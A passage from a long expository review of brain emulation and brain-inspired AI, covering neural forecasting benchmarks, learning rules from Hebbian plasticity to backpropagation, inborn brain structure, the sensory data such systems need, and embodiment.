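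Zhang writes about the "digital twin", a model of one living person that changes as the person does. A machine built only to be intelligent would not need the updates, but it would still need detailed and complete measurements of at least one brain. The University of Warwick says mapping every synapse in a human brain is far beyond what is technically or economically feasible. The review suggests combining electron microscopy of small regions with statistical maps of cell types and MRI of the whole brain. This is sensible for a medical model, but it relies again on statistical wiring, which a connectome was supposed to replace.

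### Checking a model against a brain

A model can fail even if every step before verification went well, so researchers need tests that a bad model can't pass. In one kind of test, the model has to predict what the brain will do next. ZAPBench, released by Lueckmann and colleagues in 2025, is a standard example. It uses a two-hour recording of about 70,000 neurons in a single zebrafish larva, taken at roughly one frame per second. With its head fixed in place, the fish saw moving patterns, flashes and changes of light in nine conditions.

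A competing program sees a stretch of past activity and has to forecast what follows. Its score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual brightness:

error = average of |predicted − actual| over all neurons and time steps

In the version Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the program trains on 70% of the recording, taken from eight of the nine conditions. The testers then try it on unseen stretches from those eight conditions and on all of the ninth, to see whether what it learned carries over to a new situation.

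Immer and colleagues (2025) entered a network that forecasts the raw video without first separating it into neurons. It did better than programs that track individual cells when given only a short stretch of past activity, and about as well when given a longer one. In the unseen condition, it predicted the next frame better than frames further ahead. Training it on two other fish as well didn't help.

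Immer and colleagues' network contains no wiring and no model neurons, so it is a simulation, not an emulation, however well it forecasts. ZAPBench also misses most spike timing because its data has only one frame per second. It should become more useful once researchers finish the connectome of the same fish, because they can then test whether adding the real wiring improves the forecasts.

Simeon and colleagues (2024) estimated how much data is needed to forecast neural activity without a wiring diagram. They trained networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict activity about 20 time steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. Each doubling of the data divided the error by about 1.57. At that rate, forecasting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

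A more serious weakness of passive recordings is that they may not show which neuron drives which. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other or a third may be driving both, and a model can get this wrong and still forecast well. To find out, researchers have to switch one neuron on or off and see what happens to the other. This is why the tests in which Shiu and colleagues silenced and activated neurons are stronger evidence than a match to recordings alone would be. Haspel and colleagues (2023) proposed doing this for every neuron in the worm, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

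Larger brains have far too many pairs of neurons to test them all. The fly's 140,000 neurons make about 2 × 10¹⁰ ordered pairs. Pospisil and colleagues (2024) point out that only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, which leaves roughly two million to measure. They call the resulting map of which neurons influence which the "effectome". Their shortcut assumes that neurons without a synapse between them have little direct effect on each other. Randi and colleagues found that assumption unreliable in the worm.

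## Learning rules and inborn structure: the software of a brain-inspired system

The builders of a brain-inspired system need rules for changing its connections and a structure to start from. The system learns the rest from experience, so they don't need a connectome. Bostrom expected the rules and the starting structure to be fairly simple, with perhaps two or three learning rules and little inborn detail. His "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough about them by about 2012.

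### Strengthening connections between active neurons

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. In its simplest form, the rule is

Δw = η x y

where w is the strength of the synapse, x is the sending neuron's activity, y is the receiving neuron's activity, and η is a small number called the learning rate. Suppose η is 0.1, x is 1 and w is 0.5, and the receiving neuron's activity is simply w times x, or 0.5. The synapse strengthens by 0.05, to 0.55. Next time the receiving neuron responds more strongly, so the synapse grows by 0.055, and it keeps growing without limit. In 1982 Erkki Oja added a term that holds it back:

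Δw = η y (x − y w)

With the same numbers, the first step is 0.0375, and w eventually settles at 1.

Hebbian learning is biologically plausible because each synapse uses only information available at that synapse. It needs no teacher to find inputs that tend to occur together. But the rule doesn't depend on how good the network's output is. Bostrom suspected that the brain must supplement it with learning from rewards and perhaps with rules not yet discovered. O'Reilly (2026) goes further in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, calling Hebbian learning "essentially a non-starter" as an explanation of how the many layers of the cortex learn together.

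Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) is a version in which the order of the spikes matters. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse strengthens, and if it fires shortly after, the synapse weakens:

Δw = +A e^(−Δt/τ) if the sender fires first, −A e^(−Δt/τ) if it fires second

Here Δt is the gap between the two spikes. With A = 0.01 and τ = 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds changes the synapse by 0.0061, up or down. The rule is attractive because it seems to pick out causes. However, the classic experiments used isolated pairs of spikes, with a second between pairs, and O'Reilly points out that the pattern breaks down when neurons fire as densely as they do in real life. The change then depends more on how much calcium enters the receiving cell. A little calcium weakens the synapse and a lot strengthens it.

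### Learning from reward

An animal can also learn from the gap between the reward it expected and the reward it got. A simple version, which *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* applies to monkeys, is

V ← V + α (R − V)

where V is the expected reward, R is the actual reward and α is the learning rate. The difference R − V is the reward prediction error. If α is 0.1 and an animal that expects nothing gets a reward of 1, the error is 1 and V rises to 0.1. Next time the error is 0.9 and V rises to 0.19. After ten rewards V is about 0.65, and if the experimenter then withholds the reward, the error is −0.65.

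The rule explains an effect called blocking, which Leon Kamin discovered in rats. Once a rat has learned that one cue predicts an outcome, it learns almost nothing about a second cue presented alongside the first. The outcome is no longer a surprise, so there is no error to learn from.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule in the 1980s so that it could run continuously instead of trial by trial. In their temporal-difference learning, the error is

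δ = r + γ V(next) − V(now)

where r is any reward received at that moment and γ discounts rewards that are further away. Suppose a tone has a value of 0.2, it leads to a state with a value of 0.8, and γ is 0.9. The error is 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52, so the tone gains value even though no reward has arrived yet.

In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like this error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) reports that between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons fired more for an unexpected reward, didn't change for an expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive. Later, Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, and the rats learned about the second cue after all. This is strong evidence that dopamine causes learning.

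The match is not perfect. Many dopamine neurons, especially outside one pathway, don't carry this signal, and in 2013 researchers found that dopamine can rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. The newest challenge, from Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, concerns the learning rate. They taught thirsty mice that a tone predicted sugar water. Mice that waited about a minute between trials needed 94 trials on average, while mice that waited ten minutes needed only 8.8. Both groups needed about the same total training time, under two hours.

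In the standard model, each pairing of cue and reward moves V by a fixed share of the error, α, so nine-tenths of the pairings shouldn't fail to add to learning. A programmer could make α grow with the time between rewards, but the theory gives no reason to. Burke and colleagues suggest that each reward prompts the brain to look back for the cues that came before it. Researchers therefore don't yet agree on a rule for even the best-studied learning signal in the brain.

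### Backpropagation and Bostrom's prediction

Backpropagation is the standard way to train artificial neural networks. It works out how much each connection contributed to an error in the output, then changes each one to make the error smaller. Take a chain of two connections, with an input x of 1, a first weight w₁ of 0.5 and a second weight w₂ of 0.6. The middle unit has an activity of 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the output should have been 1, the error e is 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, the updates are

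Δw₂ = η × e × (activity of the middle unit) = 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.035

Δw₁ = η × (e × w₂) × x = 0.1 × 0.42 × 1 = 0.042

The new output is 0.542 × 0.635, or about 0.344, which is a little closer to 1. In a large network, the program passes errors back through the layers in the same way, starting from the output.

Bostrom wrote that backpropagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well. This was badly wrong. OpenAI used backpropagation to train GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights that it described in 2020. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (2026) explains that the method scales because it calculates each neuron's error once and reuses it for all of that neuron's incoming weights. The computation for one example therefore grows only in proportion to the number of weights. Training big networks still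 required graphics chips, far more data, and design changes such as shortcuts between layers, which stop the error signal from fading on its way back.

His other objection was that backpropagation needs a correct answer for every output neuron, and he couldn't see where those would come from outside specialised tasks. Language models are trained to predict the next word, so the text supplies the correct answers and nobody has to label it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the word that actually follows should have had a probability of 1.

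### Substitutes for backpropagation

Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain runs backpropagation as computers do. The main difficulty, as the example above shows, is that the change to w₁ depends on w₂, the strength of another connection. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025) calls this the weight transport problem and notes that synapses generally carry signals one way, so a neuron has no obvious way to get this information. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) adds that the network must store all its activity and can't start the backward pass until the forward pass has finished.

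Researchers have tried to relax each of these requirements. In 2016 Lillicrap and colleagues showed that a network can often learn even if errors travel back through fixed random connections instead of exact copies of the forward ones. But in 2018 Bartunov and colleagues found that this and related methods did much worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In another approach, predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer, and synapses change to reduce the local prediction errors. According to *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), the main challenge has been getting it to work in networks of more than ten layers on datasets the size of ImageNet, let alone in language models. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, from August 2026, concludes that no alternative yet matches backpropagation's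 combination of scalability, generality and fit with existing hardware.

O'Reilly argues that the brain approximates backpropagation. In his theory, a network of neurons first settles into a state that reflects its prediction. About a tenth of a second later, signals passing through the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, push the network towards a state that reflects what actually happened. The error is the difference between these successive states, so the brain doesn't need separate neurons to represent it. A synapse strengthens if activity rises from prediction to outcome and weakens if it falls. Two-way connections spread these differences through the layers.

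His group tested this by stimulating pairs of connected neurons in a laboratory preparation. When both cells went from 25 to 50 spikes per second, the synapse strengthened, and when they went from 50 to 25, it weakened. A constant rate of 50 had no effect, although a simple Hebbian rule predicts the most strengthening in that case. The result comes from the theory's own supporters and covers only one type of preparation. O'Reilly has built the rule into working networks of spiking neurons, but he doesn't report any that approach the size of a language model.

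### How many rules?

Recent evidence suggests that even a single neuron uses more than one learning rule. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) watched individual synapses in the cortex of mice during learning. Synapses on the basal dendrites, which are near the cell body, strengthened when they were active as the neuron fired, much as Hebb proposed. Those on the apical dendrites, which reach towards the brain's surface, strengthened when they were active together with neighbouring synapses. When the team stopped the neurons from firing, basal synapses strengthened less, but apical ones were unaffected. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* notes that artificial networks typically use the same rules throughout.

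Another rule operates in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* describes how one long electrical event in a neuron's outer dendrites can strengthen synapses that are active seconds before or after it. This needs no repetition, so it may help explain how people remember something that happened only once.

If each of these mechanisms counts as a rule, Bostrom's "two or three" is too low. That matters little for his argument, because a program with six learning rules isn't much harder to write than one with two. His claim that researchers were "not very far" from knowing the rules has held up worse, because nearly thirty years later specialists still disagree about whether the cortex does anything like backpropagation.

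### Evidence for a flexible cortex

Bostrom argues that little of the brain's structure is innate, relying mainly on evidence about the cortex, which does most high-level processing. He cites an experiment in which Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. Neurons there came to respond to visual features. In a follow-up published in 2000, when light activated only the rewired cortex, the ferrets responded as if they saw it. The experiments show that input strongly affects what a piece of cortex becomes. But the rewired region's map of visual features was less orderly than a normal one, so its origin as hearing cortex still made a difference.

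He also cites Cohen and colleagues (1997), who found that magnetic pulses over the visual cortex disrupted Braille reading in people blind from an early age. That region must therefore have been helping them to read by touch. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer objected in 2023 that such cases may not show cortex taking on an entirely new function, because the visual cortex might always have received some information from touch, which blindness made more important.

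Bostrom points out that the cortex has much the same layers and circuit types in every region and even across species. This suggests that evolution enlarged the human cortex by repeating a common design. But the uniformity is only approximate. The primary visual cortex, for instance, is unusually dense with neurons, and the motor cortex has only a thin version of the layer that receives most sensory input elsewhere.

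### What the genes can and can't specify

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a simple calculation in 2019. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters, each worth 2 bits, which comes to 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of the targets of 10¹⁴ synapses would take

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome, most of which has nothing to do with the brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Because of it, genes can contain only compact rules for growing the brain's wiring, not a diagram of it.

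This seems to support Bostrom, since it rules out a separate inborn blueprint for every synapse. But Zador argues that animals owe most of their abilities to those compact rules and relatively little to clever learning. In 2024 he and his colleagues tested the idea by compressing the weights of trained artificial networks by several orders of magnitude, then expanding them again. Some of the restored networks performed nearly as well as the originals without any further training. A small set of instructions can therefore encode a great deal of skill, at least for the fairly simple tasks they tried.

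Animal behavior that appears with little or no experience is evidence for his view. A foal can walk within hours of birth. In a 1991 study, human babies less than an hour old turned further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one. Laboratory mice that have never seen a hawk flee or freeze when a dark disc expands above them.

Many of these abilities depend on older structures beneath the cortex. The reaction to the disc involves a circuit in the midbrain. One type of neuron in the hypothalamus, a small region that regulates the body's needs, drives hunger. When researchers switch these neurons on, well-fed mice start eating within minutes. Cells this specialised don't seem to be products of general-purpose learning.

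The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Arcaro and colleagues raised monkeys without letting them see faces, and reported in 2017 that the animals didn't develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces. So an inborn circuit may make a baby look at faces, and the cortex may then learn about them from what the baby sees. If so, Bostrom was roughly right about the cortex but said too little about the circuits that direct its learning. Someone building a brain-like system would have to work out what those circuits do, and nobody has a full list of the ones behind human social instincts.

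### Byrnes's learning and steering subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, based a design on this division in 2022. His "learning subsystem" includes the cortex and cerebellum and makes up about 96% of the human brain by volume. Its layout and learning rules are inborn, but its output is useless until it has learned something. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that evolution specified. It supplies rewards and triggers reactions such as fear and hunger.

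Genes can't wire an inborn circuit in advance to recognize what a learned thought means. They can build a detector for something small that scuttles, but not for the sentence "there's a spider in your shoe". To solve this, Byrnes proposes a set of trainable predictors between the two subsystems. When a real spider sets off the detector, the steering subsystem produces a fright, and a predictor learns which activity in the cortex came just before. Later, the thought of a spider is enough to activate the predictor, and the steering subsystem can react to the predictor's signal.

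The design is plausible, and it makes clear that a brain-like system's motives would depend on what its builders put in the steering subsystem. But it is a theory in words and diagrams, with no working system to test.

### The Thousand Brains Project

Jeff Hawkins's Thousand Brains Project has a working system called Monty. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes its design, whose basic unit is modeled on the cortical column, a small vertical section of cortex. In Hawkins's theory, every column learns complete models of objects by combining what it senses with how the sensor moves.

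Each of Monty's learning modules stores an object as a set of points in space, with the shape and colour of the surface at each. To recognise something, the module keeps a list of hypotheses, such as "this is a mug, lying on its side, and I am touching the handle". When the sensor moves by v, the module updates its supposed location on the object:

x_new = x_old + R⁻¹ v

where R is the object's supposed rotation. It then compares what it senses with what it has stored near that location. A match raises the score for the hypothesis. A mismatch in shape lowers it, but a mismatch in colour doesn't, so Monty can still recognise a mug that someone has painted. If a mug and a soup can are the leading candidates, it can move its sensor to where the handle ought to be. Several modules can also share their hypotheses and reach an answer in fewer steps.

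Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on 77 simulated household objects.

| Condition | Objects identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% |
| New rotations | 93.0% |
| New rotations and noisy sensing | 88.1% |
| The same, with every object turned blue | 73.1% |

After a single view of each object, Monty recognised about half of them from new angles. It also forgot little when it learned the objects one after another. Leadholm and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a standard type of image-recognition network, the same way, and it lost much of what it had learned earlier. Monty's learning is local and roughly Hebbian, so storing a new object doesn't disturb the old ones.

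The comparison favours Monty in some respects. A transformer pretrained on 14 million photographs identified the objects about as well as Monty but judged their rotation less accurately. Leadholm and colleagues calculate that its training took 528 million times as much computation as Monty's, but most of that went into learning thousands of categories that Monty has never seen. Monty also saw each object alone in a simulator, and the computation it needs for recognition grows with each object it learns. *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026) criticises Monty for discarding the order of its observations, which is important in Hawkins's theory, and proposes using STDP to preserve that order.

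The Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025), a video by Hawkins, lists adding capabilities among the goals for 2026. Monty learns objects quickly and with little computation, but it still needs new capabilities. It has no language, and nobody has shown that the same method can learn abstract subjects like mathematics, although Hawkins's theory predicts that it can.

### What leading AI systems owe to neuroscience

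The oldest ideas in today's leading AI systems came from the study of brains and behaviour. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described simplified neurons in 1943, and artificial networks still use a modified version of them. Image-recognition networks use local feature detectors based on studies of the visual cortex in cats. The influence is clearest in learning from reward. Dudhabhate and Costa trace temporal-difference learning back to experiments on animals, and *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* credits this method with most of the real-world successes of reinforcement learning. When OpenAI trained language models to follow instructions in 2022, it used an algorithm that calculates temporal-difference errors.

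The parts that made language models so capable owe much less to the brain. Google researchers designed the transformer, the type of network behind these models, in 2017 to translate text efficiently on parallel chips. Backpropagation applies calculus, and engineers kept it because it worked, regardless of what biologists thought of it. AI developers made progress without the brain's learning rules, whereas Bostrom had expected AI to advance once neuroscientists had found them.

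Some ideas about how the brain learns now come from AI. O'Reilly thinks the cortex approximates backpropagation mainly because no other method has trained such powerful networks. That is suggestive, but part of backpropagation's advantage comes from how well it suits graphics chips, which is irrelevant to how the brain evolved.

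## How much sensory input a brain-like system needs

Cameras, microphones and touch sensors can deliver plenty of data, and Bostrom expected sensory input to be "easily provided even with present technology". But data alone may not be enough. A system that starts like a newborn must be able to learn from it. An emulation of an adult brain has already done most of its learning, but its input must arrive in the form the original brain's nerves would have carried, and it may stop working normally if the input stops.

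### The amount of data

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the capacity of each optic nerve's million fibres at 100 million bits a second or less, because strong stimuli drive them at about 50 spikes a second and each spike carries about 2 bits. At a more ordinary 5 spikes a second, the figure falls to 10 million. This agrees with an estimate that Koch and colleagues made in 2006 by scaling up recordings from guinea pigs' eyes. Eighteen years of 16-hour days last about 3.8 × 10⁸ seconds, so two eyes would deliver

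2 × 10⁷ bits per second × 3.8 × 10⁸ seconds = 7.6 × 10¹⁵ bits

or roughly 10¹⁵ bytes.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has used similar arithmetic since 2024 to argue that text alone can't produce human-level intelligence. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received around 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. LeCun estimated that a large language model is trained on about a fifth as many bytes of text.

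Training sets have since matched the amount of data a four-year-old has taken in. Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes at four bytes per token. Video collections are larger still. Meta trained its 2025 model V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of internet video, nearly ten times as long as 18 years of waking life. A high-quality YouTube stream runs at about 8 million bits a second, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*. A million hours at that rate would come to 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bytes, although AI developers usually shrink the pictures first. Bostrom was therefore right about the quantity of data.

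Children need far fewer words than language models do. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* estimates that a child hears just over 42 million words between the ages of one and five, assuming eight hours of exposure a day. Qwen3's training text was several hundred thousand times as long.

### Why raw bits overstate what there is to learn

A child who stares at a blank wall for a minute receives about a billion bits and learns almost nothing. Much of what the eyes send is repetition, so the figure of 10¹⁵ bytes is a poor measure of the useful information a child gets.

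Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour expresses only about 10 bits a second. A fast typist produces two words a second, or about ten characters, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. The estimate leaves out anything that doesn't affect the task. For example, pressing a key slightly harder doesn't count because it doesn't change the text (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). Perception seems to be about as slow. A champion who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds takes in 65 bits, or about 12 bits a second.

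At 10 bits a second, 18 years of waking life would add up to less than half a gigabyte, or about one two-millionth of the raw input. Zheng and Meister consider the objection that the brain also absorbs a great deal unconsciously. They discuss experiments in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning this perfectly takes only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

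The 10-bit figure is a useful correction to LeCun's argument, but it measures how much a brain retains. A learner may have to see far more than it retains, so an engineer can't use the figure to decide how much video to provide. For example, measuring a coin's bias to within about a thousandth takes roughly a million tosses, or a million bits of data, for a result worth about ten bits.

People who are blind from birth are better evidence. They receive no pictures, yet they can grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else. So a brain-like system probably doesn't need 10¹⁵ bytes of visual data, as long as its other senses and its contact with people are rich enough.

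### Learning from infants' head cameras

Several teams have tested what a machine can learn from roughly what a child sees and hears. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking time. They trained a fairly generic network to match video frames with the words spoken at the time, and it learned what many everyday words referred to. Vong and Lake extended the work to three children and seven times as much data in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025).

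These networks learned in a way no child could, because the researchers shuffled the recordings and replayed them up to 400 times. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, tried a single pass through one child's video in its original order. They tested the network by giving it a word, such as "ball", and four pictures to choose from. The standard method scored barely above chance. A new method, which groups the video into events of about three minutes and replays stored samples as it goes, recovered about half of the lost accuracy. But this method could store up to 60% of the video. When it could store only 12%, its best score fell from 45.0% to 38.5%, hardly better than a simpler replay method's.

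Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, got worse results from 863 hours of infants' video. Their networks did little better than guessing on two-choice tests of vocabulary and grammar. The tests included rare words and unfamiliar styles of picture, which may explain part of the gap.

| Training data | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One child's video, shuffled, 400 passes (Jiang and colleagues) | 57.3% | 25% |
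| The same video, one pass in order, standard method | 27.5% | 25% |
| The same video, one pass in order, new method with replay | 43.4% | 25% |
| 863 hours of infants' video (Lin and colleagues) | 50.5% to 53.6% | 50% |
| Instructional videos | 51.5% to 56.1% | 50% |
| Captioned photographs | 61.9% to 66.5% | 50% |

Lin and colleagues kept the amount of training data similar across the last three rows, so quantity doesn't explain the differences. The main difference is how well the words match the pictures. A caption describes its photograph, while a parent may be talking about lunch as the child looks at a shoe. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between words and images was 0.916 for the captioned photographs and 0.012 for the infants' video. But one network scored 61.2% even after the researchers mismatched three-quarters of the captions, so it could tolerate a lot of irrelevant speech.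 Lin and colleagues suggest that children find the relevant moments by following where people look and point.

Training on vision without words has gone much better. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a network on 868 hours of children's video, about three months of waking life. The network receives one frame and a tenth of another from less than half a second later, and has to predict the rest of the later frame. It must use the first frame to infer what things look like and the scattered pieces of the second to infer how they have moved. The researchers can then find an object's outline by shifting one small piece of it and checking which other parts of the picture the network moves.

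Given pairs of pictures like those from two eyes, the network judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, without further training. It also came close to systems trained on labelled examples at tracking movement and separating objects. A version trained on just 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks. But the tests covered very short intervals and didn't check whether the network could track an object that had gone out of sight.

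Cameras can supply enough data to learn a good deal about space and movement. Learning words from the same data is harder, and it isn't clear whether this is due to the learning methods or the recordings. A camera worn on a child's head doesn't show exactly where the child is looking or record what the child touches. A network trained on recordings also can't act to change what it sees next.

### Artificial senses

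Vision and hearing are the best developed artificial senses. Ordinary cameras and microphones provide enough detail for most purposes, and some devices already produce output rather like a nerve's. An event camera, for instance, sends a signal from a pixel only when the brightness there changes.

Artificial touch sensors have improved since 1998. The palm and fingers of one human hand have about 17,000 touch-sensing nerve fibres. Meta says that Digit 360, a fingertip-shaped sensor it announced in 2024, has over 8 million sensing points. But few robots have anything like skin over the rest of their bodies.

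Balance and body position are easier. Phones contain cheap sensors for rotation and acceleration, which do much the same job as the inner ear, and robots measure the angles of their joints directly. The brain also receives signals about how far and how fast muscles are stretching, so an emulation would have to convert joint angles into muscle lengths.

Artificial smell is far behind human smell. Sandberg and Bostrom count about 350 working genes for smell receptors in humans, whereas electronic noses usually have at most a few dozen kinds of sensor and recognise only the substances their makers trained them on. This gap probably matters little for intelligence, since people with no sense of smell think normally.

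Bostrom's list leaves out signals from inside the body, such as hunger, heartbeat and the level of oxygen in the blood. No sensor can supply these to a machine that doesn't eat or breathe, so its builders would have to simulate them. Zanichelli and colleagues include hormones and neuropeptides among the inputs an embodied emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom think fairly simple models of oxygen, nutrients and hormones might be enough. Leaving out the body's internal signals could have odd effects, because the circuits that drive hunger and other needs would still be there but would get no signal that a need had been met.

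An emulation could also live in a virtual world, where software generates the input for every sense. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating a convincing world would take several hundred teraFLOP/s, less than the rated speed of one H100 chip. Realistic touch may require updates thousands of times a second, while the signals for balance need very little computation.

### Putting the signals on the right nerve fibres

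The builders of a brain-inspired system can choose any input format and let the system learn to use it. An emulation of an adult brain is less flexible because its visual areas are adapted to spikes from about two million optic nerve fibres, each of which signals a particular feature in a particular part of the scene. A camera outputs a grid of brightness values, so software has to convert these into the spikes a retina would produce.

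A simple model gives each fibre a firing rate of

r = max(0, r₀ + k₁s₁ + k₂s₂ + …)

where r₀ is the fibre's resting rate, each s is the brightness at one point, and each k is the weight the fibre gives to that point. Take a fibre that responds to a bright spot on a dark background. Suppose it rests at 5 Hz, with a weight of +40 for the centre of its patch and −40 for the surroundings. On a scale from 0 to 1, a bright centre with dark surroundings gives 45 Hz, but even light over the whole patch gives 5 Hz. The program then turns the rate into spikes. At 45 Hz, the chance of a spike in any one millisecond is 4.5%.

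Real retinas do more than this, but neural networks like those behind Carlsmith's higher estimates for the retina can reproduce much of it with a tiny fraction of the computing power the emulation needs. Working out what each fibre does is harder. If the program confused fibres that signal light with those that signal darkness, the emulation would receive something like a photographic negative. Scanning the retinas along with the brain would preserve most of the information needed to prevent this.

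Medical implants show how much error in sensory input a brain can tolerate. A cochlear implant replaces about 3,500 sensory cells in the inner ear with at most about 22 electrodes, yet many people who lost their hearing as adults learn to understand speech with one. Retinal implants have done worse. Zheng and Meister report that after decades of work on devices that use a camera's signal to stimulate the optic nerve's cells, every patient remained legally blind. Each electrode activates many neighbouring cells at once, including some that would normally signal opposite things.

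A newer implant, PRIMA, stimulates cells at an earlier stage, so the surviving retina still does part of the encoding. In a trial published in 2025, it clearly improved the eyesight of 26 of the 32 patients tested after a year. Those patients had a different disease from most earlier recipients, so the results aren't directly comparable. Software would have an advantage over both kinds of implant because it could control every fibre separately.

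An emulation meant only for intellectual work might need very little sensory input. Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer could describe scenes to blind people in words instead of sending raw images to their eyes. An emulation could likewise work from text or speech, but the words would still have to enter through its simulated eyes or ears.

### What happens without input

Young brains need input to develop normally. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel closed one eye of newborn kittens for about three months. When they opened it, few neurons in the visual cortex responded to that eye, and the kittens were nearly blind in it. Closing an adult cat's eye for as long had little effect. Builders who closely copied the brain's development would therefore have to supply the right input at the right stage, though they could also try to keep the system flexible for longer.

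Lack of human contact can do wider damage. In a study of Romanian orphans that began in 2000, researchers randomly assigned children to foster care or to remain in institutions. At four and a half, the children assigned to institutions had an average IQ of 73, compared with 81 for those in foster care and 109 for local children who had always lived with their families. The children in institutions lacked affection and conversation as well as things to see and hear, so sensory input can't explain the whole difference, and a camera and a microphone wouldn't have supplied everything they were missing.

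Adults deprived of sensory input keep what they have learned, but their brains can start to produce sensations of their own. In the 1950s researchers at McGill University in Montreal paid students to lie in a small room wearing frosted goggles and padded cuffs. Most gave up within two or three days, and many had hallucinations. In a 2004 study, ten of thirteen people who wore a blindfold for five days saw things that weren't there, from flashes of light to landscapes.

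One likely cause is that neurons become more sensitive when their input falls. Turrigiano and colleagues found in 1998 that silencing rat neurons in a dish for two days nearly doubled the strength of their synapses. In a brain without input, this strengthening could amplify random activity until it resembles a signal. An emulation with the same kind of plasticity might have the same problem. The two human-scale scenarios in Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates would avoid it because they leave out long-term changes in synapses.

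An emulation cut off from every sense might not stay awake. In 2025 Colombo and colleagues studied children after surgeons had disconnected part of their cortex to treat severe epilepsy. The isolated tissue still showed slow waves like those of deep sleep months or years later, while the children were awake. The operation also cuts the connections from the brainstem that keep the cortex alert, so the missing sensory input may not be the main cause.

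If an emulation can have experiences, running it without input could be cruel. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an "adequate" environment, which provides enough input for an emulation to function, from a "convincing" one, which the emulation could hardly tell from reality. They thought a video game's graphics and sound might be adequate for testing, but an emulated human would probably find that world confining or short of stimulation. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. By that rule, an emulated mouse should get at least the care a laboratory mouse gets, even if nobody knows whether it feels anything.

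Researchers can protect an emulation in a way they can't protect an animal, by pausing it whenever they have no input to give it. No time would pass for it until they started it again. They would also have to watch its speed, because a live camera feed would seem 100 times too fast to an emulation running 100 times slower than real time.

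## Whether a brain model needs a body

Cameras and microphones let a system sense the world, but a body also lets it act and then sense what its actions changed. Engineers call this a closed loop. Embodiment means connecting a brain model or an AI system to a real or simulated body in such a loop.

The claim that a brain model needs a body can mean different things. The strongest version is that intelligence can't develop without a body. A weaker version is that an emulation of an adult brain would stop working properly without one. A third is that an emulation of a particular person might need something close to that person's own body to remain the same person, but this matters little if the goal is only to build an intelligent machine.

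### Developing intelligence

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens must move to learn to use their eyes. They kept most of the kittens in the dark for their first weeks, then put them in a striped drum in pairs for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked around in a harness, and a bar linked it to a basket that carried the other. Both saw much the same stripes go by, but only the walking kitten controlled the movement. After about 30 hours in the drum, the walking kittens put out their paws as a surface approached and avoided a sheet of glass over a steep drop, while the carried kittens did neither.

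The experiment shows less than people often claim for it. The carried kittens caught up after about two days of running free in the light, so they had lacked a particular skill, linking sight to movement. Richard Walk and colleagues later reported that kittens could learn to judge depth without moving themselves if they had something interesting to watch.

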